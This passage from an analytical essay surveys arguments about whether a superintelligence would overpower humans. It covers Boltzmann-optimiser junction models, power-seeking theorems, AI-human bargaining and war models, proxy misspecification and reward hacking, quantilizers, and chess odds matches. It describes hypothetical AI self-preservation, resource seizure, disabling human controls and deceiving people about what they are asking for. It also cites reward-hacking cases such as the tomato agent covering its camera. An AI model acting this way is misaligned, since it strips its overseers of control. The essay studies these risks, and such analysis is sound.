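probability of a state ∝ e^(h × human value + a × agent value)

An agent with a = 10 and no opposition would cause a crash 70 per cent of the time. If humans push back with h = 10, the exponent is 9 + 9 = 18 for both trains going straight and 0 + 10 = 10 for the crash. Both trains then go straight 98 per cent of the time, and the chance of a crash falls to 0.03 per cent.

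A strong enough agent gets its way. The crash becomes more likely than both trains going straight when a > 0.9h + 0.9a, which simplifies to a > 9h. With h = 10, the two outcomes are equally likely at a = 90, and the crash is almost certain at a = 200.

We apply the test by swapping the ratings one side gives to the crash and to both trains going straight, while keeping the other side's ratings the same. The table shows the chance of a crash when h = 10.

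| Agent's power a | Original ratings | Humans swap theirs | Agent swaps its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | 99.3% | 0.005% |
| 90 | 50% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| 200 | 99.998% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

At a = 200, the agent dominates. If humans came to want the opposite of what they want now, the chance of a crash would change by about 0.002 percentage points. At a = 10, the humans dominate, although the two sides are equally powerful. At a = 90, a change in what either side wants would decide the outcome.

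Humans do so well at equal power because they have more at stake. If there is a crash instead of a clear run, they lose 0.9 and the agent gains only 0.1, so the agent needs nine times their power to make the crash as likely as the clear run. If it rated the clear run at 0.5, it would gain 0.5 from a crash and need only 1.8 times their power. A superintelligence would therefore need a much greater advantage to override people on something it barely cared about than on something central to its goal.

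This comparison relies on putting both sides' values on one scale. Cross and colleagues assume such a scale for their finite worlds, with 0 for the worst imaginable outcome and 1 for the best. The assumption is convenient in a model, but there is no agreed way to compare how much a machine and a person care about something.

In this model, the agent's power also has no effect on the odds between states it rates equally, however great that power is. Suppose the agent cares only about keeping train 1 on the straight track, and rates both states where train 1 goes straight 1 and the other two 0. As a grows, the probability of the other two states approaches zero. But the odds between the remaining two depend only on the humans, who prefer that train 2 goes straight as well. They rate the two states 0.9 and 0.7, so at h = 10 the odds in favour of the state they prefer are e², or about 7.4 to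 1, whether a is 100 or a billion. The agent decides what train 1 does and the humans decide what train 2 does, so this is a case of restricted choice.

Human wishes are safe in this way only if the agent values the two outcomes exactly equally. Suppose it has a slight preference, worth 0.01, for train 2 turning. At a = 1,000, this adds 10 to the exponent for turning, while the humans' preference adds only 2 to the exponent for going straight, so train 2 almost always turns. A real system might have practical reasons not to be indifferent, since most things that people value use materials and energy that the system could use for its own goals.

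The model leaves out much of what happens in real conflicts. For example, it holds each side's power fixed, but an agent might find it easier to weaken its opponents than to strengthen itself. At h = 10 and a = 60, the chance of a crash is 5 per cent. If the agent reduces h to 6 by disabling some of the humans' controls, the chance rises to 65 per cent with a still at 60.

The model also assumes that people push for what they really want. If the agent persuades them that the switch settings for a crash are the settings for a clear run, they will push as if they had swapped their ratings. Like Fred with his two boxes, they would be asking for the wrong thing. According to the table, this makes a crash 99.3 per cent likely even if the agent is no stronger than they are. Finally, the model doesn't allow the two sides to make a deal, though opposing sides often do when both have something to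 lose.

### Two agents in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo studied how one agent's options can shrink as another's grow. In their simulation, two programs, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, move around a maze with 31 open cells.

Their measure of an agent's options extends a definition of power from Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). For each pair of positions, it gives the future reward an agent can expect, averaged over many randomly chosen goals. A junction usually scores higher than a dead end because it is a better starting point for most goals. Optimisation power in bits, by contrast, is always relative to one particular ordering of outcomes.

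Harris and Suo trained the human program first, separately for each of its possible goals, in a world where the AI was not yet pursuing anything. They then froze the human program's behaviour and trained the AI to do as well as possible against it. This order reflects their assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that human behaviour would seem fixed.

The two programs' goals were statistically independent, so you couldn't predict one from the other. Positions that were good for the AI still tended to be bad for the human. In one pair of positions, the human's score was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction. The table shows the correlation between the two programs' scores over all positions, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 would mean perfect opposition.

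| | Programs can share a cell | Programs can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For the short-sighted programs, a reward one step later counted for only a tenth as much. When they could no longer share a cell, each lost options by standing next to the other. This gave them a common interest in staying apart, so their scores became less opposed.

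The same rule made the opposition worse for the far-sighted programs, which discounted rewards by only 1 per cent per step. The AI could now trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and its scores were highest in positions where it would soon be able to do so. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared quite suddenly as they increased the weight on future rewards.

Earlier experiments on a three-by-three grid varied how closely the human's and the AI's goals matched. With identical goals, the opposition disappeared, and the human did better when the AI had more options. When the goals only partly matched, the correlation between them had to reach about 0.2 before the opposition disappeared, though this figure depends on the method used to mix the goals.

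The programs got in each other's way even when they could pass through each other, because each program's reward depended on where *both* of them were. The AI could therefore affect the human's reward just by moving, even though their goals were independent of each other. If each program's reward had depended only on its own position, letting them share cells would have removed the conflict.

The correlations also show how regularly one side's options shrink as the other's grow, but not how much they shrink. In the example with the corridor and the junction, the human's score fell by only 4 per cent. The experiments never let the human adapt to the AI, so they can't show which side would win. They do show that an agent can lose options to a stronger one that isn't hostile to it.

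### When a compromise beats a contest

In the junction model at a = 90, a crash and a clear run are equally likely. On average, the agent gets 0.95 and the humans get 0.45. If the two sides agreed to let both trains go straight, each would get 0.9. The humans would do twice as well and the agent would give up only 0.05. The agreement is better for both if the contest itself would reduce the agent's payoff by more than 0.05, or if the humans can offer it something worth more than that.

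In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI systems with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with people's. He uses a standard model of war in which two sides want the same resources and the winner takes whatever the fighting doesn't destroy. If each side has an even chance of winning and fighting destroys 20 per cent, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, of the original resources from war. Both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40 per cent.

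Such splits exist even when one side is much stronger. If the AI has a 95 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 76 per cent from a war, and humans can expect 4 per cent. Both sides then prefer peace if humans keep between 4 and 24 per cent. The range is always as wide as the share that fighting would destroy.

Goldstein doesn't apply the model to systems vastly stronger than humanity. As the gap in power grows, fighting destroys less. He compares the extreme case to people stepping on anthills. If the AI were 99.9 per cent likely to win and fighting would destroy only 0.1 per cent of the resources, humans could hope to keep between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of them.

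Both sides also have to agree roughly on each side's chance of winning. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 56 per cent from a war, and no split can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought a war of this kind, and each side has a reason to bluff.

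Very intelligent parties could still make such a wasteful mistake. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that good bargaining is a separate skill that does not follow automatically from intelligence. People are good at finding their way around the world, but they still have wars. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that bargaining often fails because the parties have reasons to withhold information, and greater ability does not remove those reasons.

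Expectations can also cause a conflict that neither side wants. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which humans either trust an AI or strike first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Peace can be stable, but so can mutual attack, because a side that expects to be attacked does best by attacking. If the AI's incentive to seize control is strong enough, only conflict is stable.

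Goldstein assigns payoffs to a similar choice, between limited and total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side expects to do better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

A deal can fail even when both sides know everything, if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose the resources produce one unit a year for ten years, and a war would permanently reduce this by 20 per cent. The AI has a 50 per cent chance of winning this year and a 90 per cent chance from next year on. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.4 units a year, or 4 in total. If they make peace, they can get at most the whole of this year's unit. From next year the AI can expect 0.72 units a year by fighting, so it won't accept a deal that leaves humans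 more than 0.28. Peace therefore gives humans at most 3.52 units over the ten years, and they do better by fighting now.

If they could split the output evenly for all ten years, each side would get 5 units, which is better than war for both. But the AI would have to keep its promise after it had become strong enough to break it. Goldstein expects this problem to be severe, because AI capabilities may grow quickly and in jumps. An agreement can even cause the shift in power itself, since accepting an off switch would weaken the AI and letting the AI improve itself would weaken humans.

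Both humans and AIs would lose if there were no way to make such promises. In Mohseni's model, people can halt the development of more capable and independent AI, and they do so when they expect a later deal to leave them worse off. Halting development can waste gains that both sides might have shared. Mohseni argues that a commitment is most likely to hold if the parties make it while humans still have leverage.

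Even a deal that both sides keep may be bad for people. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without a deal, and for humans that might be less than they had before AI existed. They could accept an offer because war would be worse, and still wish that nobody had built the AI.

Mohseni works out when humans can do better than this with an AI that cares nothing for them. Their leverage is the share of the AI's output that depends on their cooperation, plus the damage they could do if bargaining failed. Suppose the AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without human cooperation, and humans could destroy another 5 per cent. The AI would then give up at most 35 per cent of the resources for a deal. If AI has made resources four times as productive in human hands, people need only 25 per cent to be as well off as before, so a good deal is possible. If the AI's dependence falls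 to 10 per cent, it would give up at most 15 per cent, which is less than people need.

This calculation doesn't depend on the AI's total output, so an AI that produced a thousand times as much would still offer up to 35 per cent if it depended on people to the same degree and they could damage the same share of its output. But Mohseni assumes that a more capable AI would need people less, and that any fixed amount of damage would be a smaller share of what it produced. If both kinds of leverage fell to zero, the AI would lose by leaving people any resources it could use itself.

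## Why a goal that leaves humans out would conflict with what they want

If a superintelligence wanted a future that people also wanted, its power would not threaten what they want. The third step of the four-step claim is that a superintelligence's goal would conflict with people's, and there are two main arguments for this. One is that a system indifferent to people would still compete with them for resources. The other is that a system designed to want what people want would have an imperfect copy of their values, and strong optimisation would turn small mistakes in the copy into large losses.

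### Means that serve almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that an AI system with a harmless goal might still do harm unless people designed it carefully. He expects sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His companion paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), lists these drives as efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

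Bostrom finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to fill in tax returns, but they do it because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of much else they want. He prefers the term "instrumental goals", or subgoals. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some of these help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: continued existence, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

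A system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi may not value its own existence, but it will calculate more digits if it keeps running and nobody changes its goal. For software, keeping the goal may matter more than surviving, because a copy with the same goal would do the work just as well.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might change its own goals if others would only make a deal with someone who valued keeping promises for its own sake. Intelligence also isn't always worth the resources it uses. For example, the sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

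Even a modest goal can lead a system to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom's example is a system whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose that, when it finishes, there is a 1 per cent chance that it has made a mistake, and that each round of checks halves this chance. The first round improves its chance of success by half a percentage point, and the tenth by about a thousandth of a point. The gain never reaches zero, so if the system loses nothing by acquiring resources, it will keep acquiring them to run more checks. If each round involved even a tiny fixed loss, it would eventually stop. Bostrom accepts that a system may not seek more resources if it lacks the technology to get them easily or if equally powerful rivals already hold them.

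People are a possible threat to such a system because they might turn it off, and they are also made of matter it could use. Helping people might sometimes be the best way for it to calculate more digits, for example while it still needed their cooperation. But its behaviour would change as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a model of this competition by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. The model divides the universe into regions, and the system adds up how much it values what happens in each. Suppose people live in region A, which the system rates 5 whatever happens there, while in region B each unit of resources yields one unit of utility. If the system moves 10 units of resources from A to B and loses 2 on the way, it gains 8 units of utility in B, and its rating of A stays at 5. It would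 leave the resources in A only if moving them used up resources worth at least as much to it as those it took.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Bostrom argues from examples, and examples leave open how many goals would really favour self-preservation or more resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove a general result. They define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging how well the agent could do from its present state if it acted perfectly:

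power = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of (best achievable total reward − reward for the present state)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how heavily the agent weighs future rewards, with a reward one step later counting γ times as much. The formula leaves out the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step.

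Suppose each goal gives every place a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off stays in one state and gets an average of 1/2. An agent in a room with two spots can stay in whichever is better, and the larger of two random rewards averages 2/3. If the agent can stay in one of the spots but has to leave the other after each visit, its power, meaning this average, is about 0.59 for a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

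These averages depend on the choice of goals. If every goal gave its highest reward for being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues address this by considering how the same rewards could be assigned to different states. Suppose a far-sighted agent cares only about where it ends up, which can be off, in the kitchen or in the garden. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these outcomes, and "off" gets the 3 in two of them. In the other four, the agent does best by staying on. If there were 99 outcomes besides "off", staying on would be best in 99 per cent of the assignments.

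The proof relies on swapping rewards. Exchanging the rewards for "off" and "kitchen" turns a reward function that favours "off" into one that favours the kitchen, so every function that favours "off" has at least one counterpart that favours the kitchen. Turner and colleagues prove versions of this for environments that involve chance. They also prove a version that holds however much the agent cares about the future, provided that the options after one choice include an exact copy of the options after the other.

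Agents don't always do best by gaining power, even in this model. Turner gave an example in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. Someone can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and could spend an extra step upgrading the teleporter to reach that place too. The upgrade would increase their power, but for almost any destination they would do better to teleport there straight away.

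The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes, as the score for tidying a room did. In the game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost reaches a "game over" screen. If that screen shows the final position on the board, surviving this ghost leaves open far more endings, so most reward functions favour survival. When Filan asked what would happen if the screen were always the same, Turner replied that the most far-sighted agents would then have no general tendency to stay alive, because every game would end in the same state.

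Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same feature against the theorem. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either people could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard Dreamland's states as much the same outcome. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but it undermines the original argument, which also treats every state as a separate outcome.

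A pi calculator will calculate fewer digits if it spends its time counting sheep. Dreamland doesn't refute this simpler argument, which starts from a particular goal, whereas the theorem is meant to hold without assuming one.

### From what would help to what a system would do

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

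The example is persuasive about agents with several values, but the pi calculator has only one value. If a system's goal leaves people out, nothing in that goal makes it hold back, and the shared-means argument is strong wherever the system could easily take resources from people. Thorstad is best understood as asking for evidence that people would build such a system.

The theorem doesn't provide that evidence. An agent that gets its highest reward from being off will turn itself off, no matter how many agents with rearranged rewards would not. Counting rearrangements would give the probability of a dangerous goal only if training produced one of them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say they don't yet formally understand when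 an agent that seeks power would take it from others, a question Harris and Suo later explored with their maze.

The theorem is also limited to agents that behave perfectly and can observe everything relevant. Turner said on AXRP that for this reason, among others, the paper alone shouldn't much change anyone's view of the real-world risk. His dissertation extends the result to a wide range of imperfect decision-makers, provided that changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. It also shows that a larger share of the settings lead to power-seeking as more power is at stake. Turner notes that useful methods of training AI are often redirectable in this way. The assumption of perfect behaviour therefore matters less, but the share of settings that lead to power-seeking is still not the probability that engineers will end up with one of them.

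In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also begins with randomly chosen desires, but gets a more mixed result. Gallow finds that rational agents would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve their present desires and, as Thorstad summarises the third bias, choices that keep options open.

These biases can favour different actions. Suppose a system can either finish a task now or spend a year gaining influence first. Gaining influence gives it more choices later, so more of its possible plans begin that way. But those plans also leave more to chance. In a comment on a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. He has also argued that disempowering humans might close off options rather than preserve them, since it could leave the system with fewer agents to interact with.

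Other philosophers question whether an agent is rationally required to adopt a means because it is useful. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. If so, a rational superintelligence might let people correct its goal, but it would still compete with them for resources until they did. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, considers whether "promoting" a goal in Bostrom's argument means making success more likely or fitting the goal in some other sense, and argues that neither meaning supports the conclusion that a superintelligence would be dangerous.

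### How large a mistake has to be

Hardly anyone would deliberately give a superintelligence the sole goal of calculating pi, but people might try to give it their own values and make a mistake. Researchers often explain this risk with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop matching what people want once someone optimises for it. Turner told Filan on AXRP that this law explained why a system with a proxy would do somewhat badly, but not why it would do so badly that everyone died. He thinks power-seeking is a large part of the explanation.

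Small examples of the problem are common. Thorstad mentions an agent that had to minimise the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, also came to value the keys themselves. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad doubts that such mistakes would grow into a threat to humanity. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that alone is no reason to fear it. To be dangerous, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. He also thinks that more capable systems, trained in a wider range of situations, make fewer such mistakes.

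As evidence, he describes asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario he takes from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Its answer was no, with saving lives and preventing suffering among the reasons.

This is good evidence that a system can represent human values far better than a one-line instruction does, but weaker evidence about what the system would do. Turner points out that an AI might know exactly what people wanted and still not act on it. Thorstad accepts this distinction in his 2024 paper, but thinks that anyone who expects a superintelligence to lack moral motivation has to argue for that view.

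The effect of a small mistake in the goal also depends on how hard the system optimises. In 2009 Yudkowsky called human value "fragile", meaning that a world optimised for a slightly altered version of it might have no value by the original standard.

### Leaving one thing out

In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled human value as depending on a list of attributes, and gave an agent a proxy for that value that omitted at least one of them. Cross and colleagues report that the pair found conditions under which every such proxy leads to catastrophe.

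In an invented example, a town has €12 million to spend on schools, roads and clean water. People value the result at the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the three amounts in millions of euros, so halving any one amount lowers that value by one point. The agent's proxy omits water, so, starting from an equal split, the agent moves money from water into schools and roads.

| Spent on water | Spent on schools and on roads, each | Proxy value | Human value |
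|---|---|---|---|
| €4 million | €4 million | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| €1 million | €5.5 million | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| €250,000 | €5.875 million | 5.11 | 3.11 |
| €62,500 | €5.969 million | 5.15 | 1.15 |

The agent gains less than 0.05 points from the last change, while people lose almost 2. The agent isn't hostile to clean water, but by its own standard, any money left there could do slightly more good elsewhere. If it removes the last euro, human value falls without limit.

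The loss depends on how badly people need what the goal leaves out. If human value were the sum of the square roots instead, it would fall only from 6 to 4.9 when the water budget reached zero. Leaving out a luxury might therefore be tolerable, even though leaving out water is not.

Cross and colleagues report that the philosopher Sven Neth, in a 2026 review, called this work insightful but thought it covered too few kinds of proxy. A proxy might depend on everything people care about and still be simpler than their real values. In the example, it might include all three budgets but give them the wrong weights.

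### When the copy is almost right

Cross and colleagues take up this suggestion and add two other kinds of imperfect copy. In each case, researchers test an agent's values before letting it optimise the world, and the paper examines whether catastrophic values could pass the test. They call values "catastrophic" if the average human value of the outcome falls to its minimum as optimisation power grows without limit. This must hold for every optimiser that fits their definition and every starting distribution that gives all states some chance.

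The first test limits the share of states that the agent rates differently from people. In a finite world where people rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever the test allows even one wrong rating. Such a proxy can be built by copying the human ratings and changing the rating of the worst state to a perfect 1. The proxy is then wrong about only one state, but the agent rates that state highest. This is how the agent at the railway junction came to rate a crash highest.

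Two switches have only four possible states, so researchers could check them all. Twenty switches have 1,048,576, and a catastrophic proxy would pass a test that allowed an error rate of one in a million.

If people rate some states as perfect, the test can be less strict. A proxy can be catastrophic only if the agent overrates at least one bad state and misjudges every perfect one, because an optimiser could end up in any perfect state the agent judged correctly. This assumes that people use at least three different ratings. If 50 of 1,000 states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy requires at least 51 mistakes, an error rate of at least 5.1 per cent.

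A proxy that doesn't meet this definition can still do harm. Suppose the agent rates all 50 perfect states correctly but also rates the worst state 1. A Boltzmann optimiser that started with all states equally likely would end up in the worst one about 2 per cent of the time, while another optimiser might go straight to it.

The second test applies to worlds that can vary continuously, for example in the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Researchers sample states and allow the agent's ratings to differ from the human ones by a small tolerance, and by more in a small share of cases. A catastrophic proxy can always pass, however small the tolerance and the share. It closely follows human values nearly everywhere but has a spike at the state people like least, which can be so narrow that sampling would almost never find it.

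The agent also needs a lot of power to find the spike. Suppose people give the best tenth of the world a rating of 1 and the agent gives it 0.9. The agent also gives a rating of 1 to a millionth of the world that people rate 0, and rates everything else much lower. (Both regions are flat to keep the arithmetic simple.) If every part of the world is equally likely at the start, a Boltzmann optimiser with k = 50 ends up in the bad region about 0.15 per cent of the time. At k = 115 the two regions are about equally likely, and at k = 200 it ends up in the bad one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. People who watched the agent at k = 50 would see it do very well and have little warning of what more power would do.

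The third test requires the agent to care about every attribute that people care about, and always to prefer more of each. It can still weigh them differently than people do. The paper's example is an AI system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. It can buy cheap ingredients and serve many people, or buy expensive ones and serve fewer people better.

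If a is satisfaction, b is meals, and the budget allows any combination with a² + b² ≤ 1, then people who value 2a + b can get at most 2.24. An agent that maximises a + 2b gives them 1.79, or 80 per cent of that maximum. An agent that cares almost exclusively about meals also passes the test, and it could reduce the value people get to about 1, or 45 per cent of the maximum.

In general, a proxy that passes the test can still leave people as badly off as they would be in the worst efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nothing can improve without something else getting worse. The test ensures that a powerful agent heads for such outcomes, so this one would not just burn the ingredients. A total catastrophe requires an unusual set of possibilities, in which some state is neither better in every respect nor worse in every respect than any other.

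### How likely such mistakes are

Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They describe the proxy with the spike as "not particularly natural", and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require knowing how probable each proxy is. There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, which would make a spike exactly where people would least want it less likely. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so this evidence doesn't yet give us a probability.

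Less perfectly placed mistakes can also do great harm. Suppose the agent rates one in every 100,000 states, chosen at random, higher than any good state. The twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, so there would probably be about ten such mistakes, and the chance of none is about 0.003 per cent. A strong enough optimiser would then choose one of the overrated settings. Since the mistakes are random, its choice would be no better on average than a random setting, which would be disastrous if most settings caused a crash.

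Real errors are not random either. The agent with the bucket failed where its observations differed from the actual state of the tomatoes, and training pushed it towards that situation because doing nothing there still earned a reward. Such errors are easier to foresee than random ones, but optimisation is also more likely to lead to them.

According to Cross and colleagues, Gao and colleagues (2023) found regular mathematical relationships for how much value over-optimisation destroys in GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. Kwa and colleagues (2024) worked out conditions under which training a model on people's judgements of its answers is likely to have catastrophic results.

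Best-of-n sampling, in which a program keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, is a simple example. Suppose a reward model scores most answers correctly, and these are equally likely to have any quality between 0 and 1. One answer in a thousand is worthless but gets a higher score than all the others.

| Answers drawn | Chance of choosing a worthless answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
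| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

The reward model is equally accurate in every row. Drawing more answers helps at first because most high-scoring answers are good, but beyond about 30, the program increasingly selects answers that the reward model has mistakenly scored too high.

### Limiting the search

One response is to build systems that don't look for the highest score. Cross and colleagues recommend research into one such design, the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the available actions. If q is a tenth, it picks from the top tenth without favouring the actions that score highest within it.

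This limits how far the quantilizer can exploit a mistake. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally, so with q = 1/10, a worthless answer that came up once in 1,000 draws now comes up at most once in 100. In the example, the average quality is 0.94, about as good as the best row of the table. More computing power doesn't reduce that average, because the quantilizer still chooses from the same tenth.

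The original distribution has to be reasonably safe and include good solutions often enough. A quantilizer that chose from the top tenth of random Rubik's Cube positions would almost never solve the cube. A 1 per cent chance of a bad choice is also not very reassuring if the system makes thousands of choices and one of them could be irreversible.

Turner developed another kind of limit, attainable utility preservation. The agent is rewarded for its task but penalised for changing its ability to achieve other goals, compared with doing nothing. Those other goals can be chosen at random. In one experiment, the agent could reach its destination quickly by pushing a box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path around it. With the penalty, the longer path scores better. Turner hoped that an agent that stayed able to pursue many goals would also stay able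 to pursue the right one once people had worked out what it was.

He has since become less hopeful about using the method to make very powerful systems safe. If such a system had a knob that controlled how much impact it could have, he said on AXRP, competing firms would be under pressure to turn it up a little further. Firms would face the same pressure when setting q. In the example with the faulty reward model, moving from the top half of the answers to the top tenth raises the average quality from 0.75 to 0.94, which would give a firm good reason to continue, even though every answer in the top thousandth is worthless.

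## Whether a stronger optimiser would win control

Who wins a contest depends on how well each side plans and what resources it has. A new superintelligence might plan far better than people but have far fewer resources, with no factories, no police, and only computers that belonged to somebody else. The four-step claim holds only if better planning makes up for that. Chess is a good place to look for evidence because a handicap takes a known amount of material away from the stronger player.

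### Starting without a knight

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program, far stronger than any human. Its developers run versions that start the game with a piece missing, which is called giving odds. The table shows how these versions have scored against people, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

| Leela gives up | Opponent | Opponent's thinking time | Leela's score |
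|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Rapid and blitz (fast games) | 3–7 |
| A knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Rapid and blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
| A rook | 17 players, from club strength to international master, November 2025 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
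| A queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang are grandmasters with almost identical ratings, and they faced the same handicap. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the difference was that Navara played an ordinary version of Leela, while Liang played one trained specially for odds games. Within nine months, the program went from losing heavily to winning comfortably.

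Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, was the only person with a winning score in the queen-for-knight challenge. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the runner-up scored 25 to 32 and that nobody else came close to an even score at that speed, though several grandmasters tried.

A larger handicap helps the human. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these programs on his home computers, reports two matches in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best fast players, lost 14–2 when Leela gave up a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it gave up a rook. Nakamura had expected the extra material to make more of a difference.

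People do much better against a stronger chess player when they have more time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela's performance rating, an estimate of playing strength based on results, was 2909 in the blitz rook games and 2321 in the slow ones. In ordinary chess, a player rated 600 points above an opponent would expect to score about 97 per cent. People had two hours for a 60-move slow game, roughly 24 times the five minutes they had in blitz, while Leela moved at blitz speed in both. If something similar is true outside chess, people's chances against a superintelligence would depend heavily on how much warning they had.

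Even with two hours, people found it hard to win with an extra rook. The website that hosted the Jerusalem games rates players' accuracy by comparing their moves with a strong chess program's. Nobody who scored below 97 per cent beat Leela, and some people lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

### How the weaker side catches up

In Jerusalem, Leela usually won by keeping the position so complicated that its opponent eventually overlooked something. The people who beat it simplified into winning endgames. Benjamin won his first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns. *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese report from VnExpress, describes such positions as a long-standing weakness of chess programs.

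An amateur can use the same approach. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal describes beating Stockfish, another leading program, when it started without its queen. By the usual piece values, the human began with 39 points of material and Stockfish with 30, an advantage of 30 per cent. Trading all the bishops and knights leaves 27 against 18, an advantage of 50 per cent. Trading the rooks as well leaves 17 against 8, more than double. Each trade also removes pieces that Stockfish could have used to set traps.

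Stockfish is about as strong as Leela in normal chess, but one version of Leela has been trained to play without its queen. A person needs to be close to international master strength to break even against that version in blitz. Winning from behind is therefore a different skill from playing normal chess well, and it seems to need its own training.

In the forum discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Kaufman (2025) explains part of the reason. He limited Leela to about 20,000 positions per move when it was a knight down, and only 800 when a queen down, because searching further made it play worse. A deep search finds the opponent's best reply to every move, so it rates every move as hopeless. The program then chooses the move that would delay defeat longest against a perfect opponent.

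Suppose a chess program is losing to a grandmaster. It can play a quiet move, after which he will almost certainly win, or set a trap that loses immediately if he sees it. If he sees such traps 60 per cent of the time, the trap gives the program a 40 per cent chance of winning. A search that assumes perfect replies rates both moves as lost and picks the quiet one because it makes the game last longer.

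In the same discussion, Uri Blass, who later organised the Jerusalem event, objected to the search itself. He said it should give each of the opponent's moves a probability and calculate the expected result. Kaufman agreed, but said that nobody had yet found a better search for these games. He chose the limit by testing Leela against programs trained to play like human grandmasters. After Benjamin's early wins he raised it to 30,000, because someone with an hour to think sees further than a blitz player. In blitz against Fabiano Caruana, one of the highest-rated players in the world, Leela then scored 8.5 out of 9.

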